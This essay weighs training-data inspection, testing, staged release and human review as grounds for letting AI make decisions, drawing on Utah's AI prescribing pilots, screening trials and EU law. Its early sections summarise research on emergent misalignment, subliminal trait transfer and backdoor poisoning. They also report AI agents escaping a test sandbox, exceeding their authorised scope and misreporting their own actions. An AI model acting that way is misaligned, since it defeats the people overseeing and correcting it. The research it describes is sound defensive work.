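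This supports the view that data is a powerful means of making systems safer, but it is less encouraging for inspection. Much of the text that seems to have made the models worse was good by ordinary standards, including accurate research on the dangers of AI. After fine-tuning, the model trained with extra bad examples chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text, so counting the bad documents in each collection would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away later if the model has seen plenty of it early on, although other ways of adding the bad examples did cause lasting harm.

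### What a reader of the data would miss

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a commercial model, GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when asked a selection of open questions unrelated to programming, it also gave harmful advice or argued that AI should enslave people about a fifth of the time, which the original model did not do.

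In a control experiment, the flawed code was the same but the user said it was for a class on computer security, and the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned something from the flawed code about what sort of assistant would supply it, and an assistant that helps a teacher is different from one that deceives a customer. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a request contained a particular signal, so a test without that signal would not have revealed the misbehaviour.

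A security expert could have found the flaws by reading the 6,000 examples, but she would probably have misjudged their effect. She could reasonably have expected the model to be bad at programming but otherwise normal, and a company using it for something else might have let the flaws pass. The damage can be reversed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reports that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. But somebody has to notice the problem first, which requires testing the model on subjects outside the fine-tuning data.

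*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, shows that a model can pick up a trait from training data in which even an expert reader would find no sign of it. The researchers gave one model, the teacher, a harmless trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it produce long lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 per cent afterwards. When the teacher had instead been fine-tuned like Betley's models, the student began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

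The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, or nearly the same one. The reason is algebraic. Suppose the shared starting weights are θ and the teacher's weights are θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training penalises the squared difference, one small step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student's weights move at least partly in the direction of Δ, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about. There is no reason to expect this of a student with different starting weights, because Δ would have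 a different effect in its network.

The algebra covers only small changes, and fine-tuning involves many steps, but the experiments suggest that the tendency persists through them. Developers now often train one model on text written by another. Knowing which model produced that text may be more informative than reading it, which is another reason to want the record of origin that the car engineers asked for.

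Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included deliberately corrupted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in every model, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Extra clean text therefore gave little protection, whereas randomly wrong labels matter less as correct ones accumulate. The main fault they planted was harmless (the model produced gibberish in response to a certain phrase), and it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for subtler faults or much larger models.

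Checking a random sample is unlikely to reveal a few corrupted documents in a modern pretraining collection. O'Brien and colleagues put the size of these collections at hundreds of millions of documents or more. If 500 million documents include 250 corrupted ones, a person who spends eight years reading a random million has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing even one, and might not recognise it. Automatic filters can check every document, but they detect only the problems they were designed to detect.

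In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of a model's training text with medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the tokens made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the public tests that researchers generally use to compare medical models, so a hospital could not have told them apart by their scores. As a remedy, the researchers checked the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught about 92 per cent of the harmful content. A hospital could use this method without seeing any training data, because it only requires the model's output.

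### What laboratories accept as evidence

The companies that train the largest models can see their own data, so how far they rely on it is revealing. In autumn 2026 OpenAI began to describe its evidence in terms of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

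Reinforcement learning is a further stage of training. A model attempts tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model therefore produces many of its own training examples. People can check the tasks and the grader in advance, but not the attempts, which don't exist until training is under way. The attempts can also do harm before anyone deploys the model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test escaped from it and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a later incident, an agent got through a gap in the network restrictions around a training run.

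OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training means getting the model to act as its developers intend. As part of this, agents and people should clean and review the training sets, and graders should penalise a model that cheats to get a high score. Containment means using secure, isolated computers that developers repeatedly try to break out of. Monitoring means watching the agents live, with alerts that reach a person on call and can pause the run. OpenAI therefore treats training data quality as just one part of alignment training, with containment and monitoring in place in case the model still behaves badly.

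IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or grading, so that they can remove its influence if necessary. Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that this is sensible, since reading the generated data might not reveal the influence. The guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, any of whom could veto the training run.

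*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to the article, in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, though The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name them.

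The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends reports Jain's view that it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stop at the limits of its permission. That might suggest the fault lay in what the graders rewarded, but OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause, and none of these reports traces the failures to the quality of the training data. They do establish that OpenAI based its decision on the model's behaviour in tests. OpenAI knew far more about the data than any customer could, but still needed the tests to find out that the model overstepped its instructions.

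By November OpenAI was using safety cases itself. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), models must pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools. It says it does so because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI is describing its own practice here, and its own staff and board committees make the decisions.

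Outsiders have started to get some access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), who may see training and evaluation data where their work requires it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will use the data, along with records of internal use and experiments on the models, to test the claim that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

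A safety case is defined as applying "in a given context", which matters to the clinic because the September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. Even if a developer showed convincingly that its model stays inside its sandbox and reports its work honestly, the clinic would still not know how often the model renews a blood thinner prescription that it should have referred to a doctor.

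## Tests, trials and gradual release as grounds for delegation

A clinic that cannot inspect a language model's training data can still observe the system's decisions. According to the main alternative to the view that data is the best safeguard, the clinic should have started with those decisions. On this alternative view, a system should be allowed to make decisions once it has decided well in enough cases, and only the engineers who build it need to care about its training data. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view because it was based on the model's behaviour in tests, but the best-known evidence for the view is much older.

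### Rules against experts

Psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) collected about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula, for instance about which prisoners would break their parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) made the same comparison across 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in just under half of them, about as accurate as the experts in roughly as many, and clearly less accurate in 8. The formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts, and the experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

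The researchers needed only the predictions and the outcomes to make these comparisons, and nothing about the cases behind each formula. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that a formula can do well without being fitted to cases. Dawes put the relevant facts on a common scale and weighted them equally, leaving only the choice of whether each fact counted for or against. For the psychiatric patients in Goldberg's study, the resulting formula had a correlation of 0.34 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for a typical psychologist. Dawes also compared predictions of how professors would later rate a group of graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' ratings, a formula fitted to some of the students and tested on others reached 0.38, and an equally weighted formula reached 0.48. The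 fitted formula was based on only about a hundred students, too few to produce reliable weights.

When a rule has no training examples to inspect, anyone who trusts it has to go by its results. But Dawes's rules still depended partly on past cases, because somebody had to know which facts mattered and in which direction. With hundreds of diagnoses to learn from, a fitted formula reached a correlation of 0.46 and easily beat equal weights. Beating the experts is also a modest achievement when the experts predict poorly. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the professors' ratings, and a clinic would be unlikely to let a renewal system act alone on that basis.

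### What a clean record proves

Even if its system makes fewer mistakes than doctors, the clinic needs to know how many it makes. Suppose a share p of the system's renewals are wrong, and doctors check n independent renewals and find nothing wrong. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

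(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases checked | Upper limit if none fails | Upper limit if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

Even if 250 renewals in a row include no dangerous ones, the rate of dangerous renewals could still be 12 in 1,000. The clinic would need 30,000 such renewals in a row to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

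The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. If engineers retrain it or change its threshold after 250 clean cases, a different system decides the next renewal, and strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. Starting again after every small repair would be absurd, but there is no general formula for how much of the old evidence still applies.

Gradual release builds a record while limiting how many people are exposed to a system whose failure rate is still uncertain. After n clean cases, the next m cases should contain no more than about 3m/n failures on average, at the same level of confidence. A clinic that had checked 250 renewals and found none dangerous could let the next 1,000 through and expect at most 12 dangerous ones. If those were clean too, it could let another 5,000 through with the same limit of 12. The releases can grow quickly as long as someone keeps checking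 the results.

### Wrong answers in the test

All this assumes that the checker can recognise a failure. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They used a program to flag labels that conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions, then asked people recruited online to judge the flagged items. The reviewers found about half of those labels wrong. The researchers estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in a test set were wrong, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs. Such errors could also make the worse system score higher. Large networks were better than small ones at reproducing the mistaken labels, but the small networks often did better on those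 items once the researchers had corrected the labels.

Newer tests have similar faults. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 5,700 questions from a multiple-choice exam that developers had long used to compare language models. They estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the exam's questions contained an error, and they found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked.

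If 3.3 per cent of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect system would appear to fail on 3.3 per cent of the cases. In a test of 30,000 cases, that would be about 1,000 false failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases would produce only three real failures, which would be hard to find among the false ones. Testers can save work by rechecking only the cases where the system and the label disagree. This removes the false failures, but it misses cases where the system and the label are wrong in the same way, as they would be if both came from the clinic's old software.

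### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah has put these ideas into practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of particular state rules for one company for a limited time, if the agency responsible for the rules agrees. Despite its title, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* was signed by both parties in October 2025. Under the agreement, the state would not enforce its licensing rules for twelve months against Doctronic's software for renewing existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement excludes new prescriptions, changes of treatment and controlled substances.

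A patient proves her identity, photographs the bottle or its label, and answers questions about her condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. The software also checks a prescription network for a more recent dose. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The list of about 190 drugs includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The agreement sets out three phases:

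| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the first step. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions and the Office's approval before it moves to the second phase. This is a clear improvement, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would have meant one or two patients per drug. It may not go far enough, though, because the agreement's list of drugs puts apixaban in the same class as aspirin. If the groups follow those classes, most of the 250 prescriptions could be for aspirin.

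Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with the system and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor, among other things. The agreement sets no pass marks for these measures and does not require the company to show the state any training data. In the proposal attached to the agreement, Doctronic wrote only that the system "has been trained on established medical protocols". Its evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included its founders. The system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the 99 per cent finding had not been peer reviewed. The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

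The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In a letter of 20 April, it asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works at every refill, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were still approving every renewal. They also described the board's role as advisory.

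In the later phases, a renewal can reach the patient before any doctor sees it. For these phases, the officials promised review soon after issue and then random sampling. They also promised that each phase would begin only once the system had proved safe in the earlier ones. Neither check is the physician's authorisation that the board considered necessary for refills. The dispute is partly about what to compare the system with. The board described careful reassessment, whereas Doctronic maintains in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The pilot cannot settle this because the agreement does not provide for a comparison group of patients whose own doctors handle their renewals.

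The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of all cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the remaining 9 per cent. They considered 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious. A second doctor then looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. As Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains, at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages imply roughly the following:

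| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renewal recommended, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Referred to a doctor, appropriately | 193 |
| Referred to a doctor, overcautiously | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with the system on about 85 per cent of all requests. Second doctors saw only the renewals that a colleague had questioned, so their opinions could raise the 97 per cent figure but never lower it. They upheld about a third of the first doctors' objections. If those objections had been random differences of opinion, independent second doctors would have upheld only about 9 per cent, so the result suggests that some of those renewals did need more information.

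The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question the software should have asked. The State of Utah has begun an independent review. Its slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is a reasonable standard for judgements on which doctors differ, but it does not measure patient outcomes.

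The early evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing minor to moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

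Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, because doctors had found many of its referrals overcautious. The Office has said it is in no hurry for this. The change would in effect move the threshold, and the 91 per cent figure would no longer apply to the system in use. TechTarget reports a related warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors may change a tool substantially after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again.

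Seven months into the program, doctors were still approving every renewal before it went out, so the published results contain no evidence about renewals without that check. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah has since removed the headache medicine butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and late that month the Office said it still had to decide whether to continue.

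### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Utah attached more specific conditions to a later pilot, in which the New York company Nolla Health began using AI on 5 October 2026 to prescribe acne treatments to adults. While Doctronic's system can only continue a treatment that a clinician chose, Nolla's can start one. Nolla's system scores the severity of acne from photographs, then uses the score and the patient's medical history to choose from eight topical medicines. According to HealthDay (2026), a physician reviews each prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly after the system has issued them. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent once a month.

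*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises the conditions for moving between stages. Nolla needs the Office's approval, at least 95 per cent agreement with the reviewing physicians, and no missed "hard stops", cases the system must pass to a physician, such as when the patient is pregnant. In the first stage, two physicians review each prescription. The Office also requires Nolla to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

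Numerical pass marks are better than none, but a trial of 100 patients gives only weak evidence that a system meets them. A system whose true rate of agreement was 92 per cent would have an 18 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The condition about hard stops is weaker than it looks, because it tests the system only on patients who have one. If five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the system catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. The Office could get much better evidence by testing the system on several hundred invented patients with hard stops, which would put nobody at risk.

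Nolla's second stage is four times as large as its first, as Doctronic's was in the signed agreement. In both cases, a first stage with no failures would still be statistically compatible with up to about 12 failures in the second. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas wrongly renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban can cause a serious bleed. The same statistical limit can therefore be acceptable for acne cream but not for apixaban. The Office is similarly less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

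Nolla's pre-launch evidence comes from the company itself. Its chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports its claim of more than 96 per cent agreement with doctors in internal tests. Neither the Office's published answers nor Holland & Knight's summary mentions any requirement to show training data. The licensing board had a larger role this time. Nolla met its members before getting approval, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

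### Evidence on a larger scale

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is an example of stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, with the software's marks to guide them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the numbers of cancers and readings, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

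| | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the group with software, screening found 29 per cent more cancers and required 44 per cent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the researchers made interval cancers their main measure. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with software, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore does not establish that software reduces interval cancers, though it rules out an increase of 20 per cent, the limit that the researchers had set in advance.

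An interval cancer counts against a procedure even if the software and every radiologist missed it, so this test does not depend on anyone agreeing with the software. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups differed only by chance and in how their mammograms were read. Utah's pilots have neither advantage. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial tested decision support and cannot show how many cancers the software would miss if it cleared low-risk women without a radiologist. The trial also used only one software product and one make of mammography machine, in one country.

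Waymo's driverless taxis provide evidence about full delegation, since nobody in the car is driving. Waymo began with staff behind the wheel, then removed them and expanded from one area to another. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. They found that the taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92 per cent fewer in which a pedestrian was injured. The estimate for serious injuries is imprecise because it is based on very few crashes. The researchers worked for Waymo, but American regulators require companies to report such crashes, so outsiders can check the counts.

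This was not a randomised trial, and the comparison depends on estimates of how often people crash on the same kinds of road, including unreported crashes. Still, differences this large would be hard to explain by faults in the estimates alone. The 56.7 million miles driven are too few to support a similar conclusion about deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That figure follows from the rule of three, and is about five times the distance driven here.

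A hospital or city similar to those studied could reasonably act on the mammography result or the crash comparison without knowing what data the software was trained on.

### Cases too rare or too new to test

A good average can hide rare failures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 instances since the start of the school year. Comparing crashes would not have revealed the problem, because a car can pass a school bus illegally many times before it hits a child.

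New circumstances can also cause many failures at once. The same month, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and enough Waymo cars stopped in the road to block traffic. The rule of three assumes independent cases, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software. Twenty thousand journeys without a failure under working traffic lights can't be counted as 20,000 independent tests of how the fleet handles a blackout.

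Meehl imagined a formula that predicts quite accurately whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, but a test on ordinary evenings would never expose this weakness. Meehl also thought that such exceptions were rare, and that experts who looked for them would often find them where there were none.

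If a drug accounts for half a per cent of the clinic's requests, the clinic would need 600,000 ordinary requests to collect the 3,000 test cases required to bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000. Constructed cases are much cheaper, but testers who write them face the same limit as the doctors who wrote cases for Watson for Oncology. For example, testers would have no reason to include the phrase that triggers a hidden fault in a poisoned language model. A record of where the training text came from might at least raise suspicion.

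Training data therefore still has some importance where tests cover too few cases. If a system learned from no patients over 80, or from few photographs of acne on dark skin, testers know where it is likely to be weak. This matters in Utah, where the first 100 acne patients may include only a handful with dark skin. Having many training examples of a case is a less reliable sign of strength, because a system can still handle that case badly.

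States license doctors on their training as well as their results. They require evidence of an approved medical school, examinations and supervised practice. One of the long-term models in Utah's slides for the licensing board follows this pattern, with federal evaluation of an AI system's training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement. The slides do not specify whether the evaluation would cover the training data.

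Even without such a scheme, a clinic that knew what was in its training data could use its doctors' time better. Suppose it issues 1,000 renewals a month, and 50 are for blood thinners that were scarce in the training examples. If doctors reviewed a random 10 per cent of all renewals, they would see about five of those 50. With the same 100 reviews, they could check all 50 and another 50 routine renewals.

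## Human review and appeal as safeguards

Even if the clinic's doctors focused their reviews on the riskiest drugs and the system passed every test, it might still refer one patient to a doctor every month, so that she keeps running out of tablets. Its record on 30,000 other people doesn't help her. She wants someone to explain why it keeps referring her, and to change the decision if the reason is wrong. Many lawyers and philosophers think she is owed this however accurate the system is on average, and that even very good data can't replace it.

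Others defend human review more practically, as a way to catch mistakes. Researchers can test whether reviewers catch them, but they can't settle by experiment whether patients are owed an answer.

### The argument for a person who can answer

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) criticise two common defences of automation. The "Awful Human Argument" is that people decide so badly that machines must be better. The "Better Together Argument" is that people decide better with a machine's help. The Wisconsin Supreme Court used a version of the second argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it held that a risk score merely gave a sentencing judge "more complete information".

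Their main reply is that automation changes what is being decided. Programs rely more on facts that are easy to count, so an admissions system will tend to give more weight to grades and test scores even if a college also wants a few students with unusual experience. In sentencing, a program can estimate whether somebody will reoffend but cannot determine how much that should matter, and a court that worries about the accuracy of the prediction may stop considering that question. The proper length of a sentence depends on what punishment is for, so it does not have a correct answer in the way that the question of guilt does.

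Solove and Matsumi's complaint that machines need numbers is weaker now that a language model can read a letter about a patient's circumstances. They also claim that nobody can verify predictions of reoffending, because the sentence itself changes what happens. That goes too far for bail, where comparing strict and lenient judges did test the predictions. Their point about values still holds, though. Somebody at the clinic chose to treat a dangerous renewal as 19 times as bad as a needless referral, and a patient who cannot get to a doctor might reasonably say that the figure is wrong for her.

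Human inconsistency can limit the harm of bias. Suppose ten employers each have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same system, with the same error rate, that chance rises to 30 per cent.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2024) criticizes a narrower group of systems, those that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. The clinic's system would join this group if the engineers trained it on hospital admissions instead of having it imitate doctors. Developers usually defend such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The paper raises seven objections and applies them to eight deployed systems, including tools for bail, hiring and child welfare. The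 answers in the second column below follow from the evidence on labels and populations and do not come from the paper.

| Objection | Could better data answer it? |
|---|---|
| An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision | Only data on what happens under each possible decision |
| The recorded outcome is not the one that matters | Often, with a better label |
| The people it decides about differ from those in the records | Often, with newer or local cases |
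| Some social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict | Mostly not |
| Accuracy differs between groups, and adjusting the algorithm does not resolve this | Partly |
| People have little chance to contest the decision | No |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Only until they change it again |

Decisions based on patterns in training data are hard to contest, even when the system is not secret, because nobody chose the patterns for reasons that an applicant could dispute. A student refused a college grant because her family earns more than a set limit can show that the income figure is wrong or campaign against the limit. If an automated system refuses her because students with her pattern of course choices have often dropped out, she can correct the record of her courses but has nothing else to argue with.

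Wang and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use such a system. This seems right for decisions like child welfare investigations, but a presumption against one kind of automation does not show that a human official would do better.

### Whether people are easier to question

Human officials are often worse than the argument assumes. Solove and Matsumi quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that algorithms can eliminate "noise", meaning unwanted variability in judgements. That variability can be enormous. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Solove and Matsumi may be right that inconsistency has its virtues, but applicants assigned to the first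 judge would have little reason to value it.

People are also unreliable about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and most praised the fabric. A doctor who explains a refusal may likewise give reasons that did not drive the decision.

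An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't accurately report what the decision-maker was thinking. When an official writes "we refused you because you earned $1,000 in the week of 3 March", the applicant can produce a payslip to show that she didn't. She needs a stated reason that others can check, and somebody with the power to change the decision if that reason is false. A program could state the reason, and could probably correct the error too if its designers had foreseen that kind of mistake. Unforeseen mistakes need a person with some discretion, which is why the law has concentrated on giving people access to one.

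### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

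An organisation could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off on each one. The EU Court of Justice limited this workaround in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would be responsible for a decision it could not explain, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so. A similar argument might apply to a doctor who signs whatever the renewal system recommends, although the court was considering a score that one company sold to another.

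In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The court decided she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency thinks the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the customer's interests against the agency's.

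Explaining what would have changed a decision works quite well in the clinic. A patient who is told "The system would have renewed your prescription if your last kidney test had been within six months" knows what to check and what to do, but not why six months is the right limit. If the system learned that limit from data, the only reason may be that doctors tended to follow it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to turn the right into a list of conditions under which organisations may decide automatically. The conditions are nearly the same as today's exceptions, but automation could count as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. This would make it much easier for a lender to argue that it needs to automate. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain.

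The governments of the member states, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, at first resisted the change to Article 22. In February 2026 they discussed a draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which no longer included the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the campaign group EDRi. The German news report *Datenschutz-Reform* also describes the change as struck out, though it calls fully automated decisions forbidden under present law without mentioning the three exceptions.

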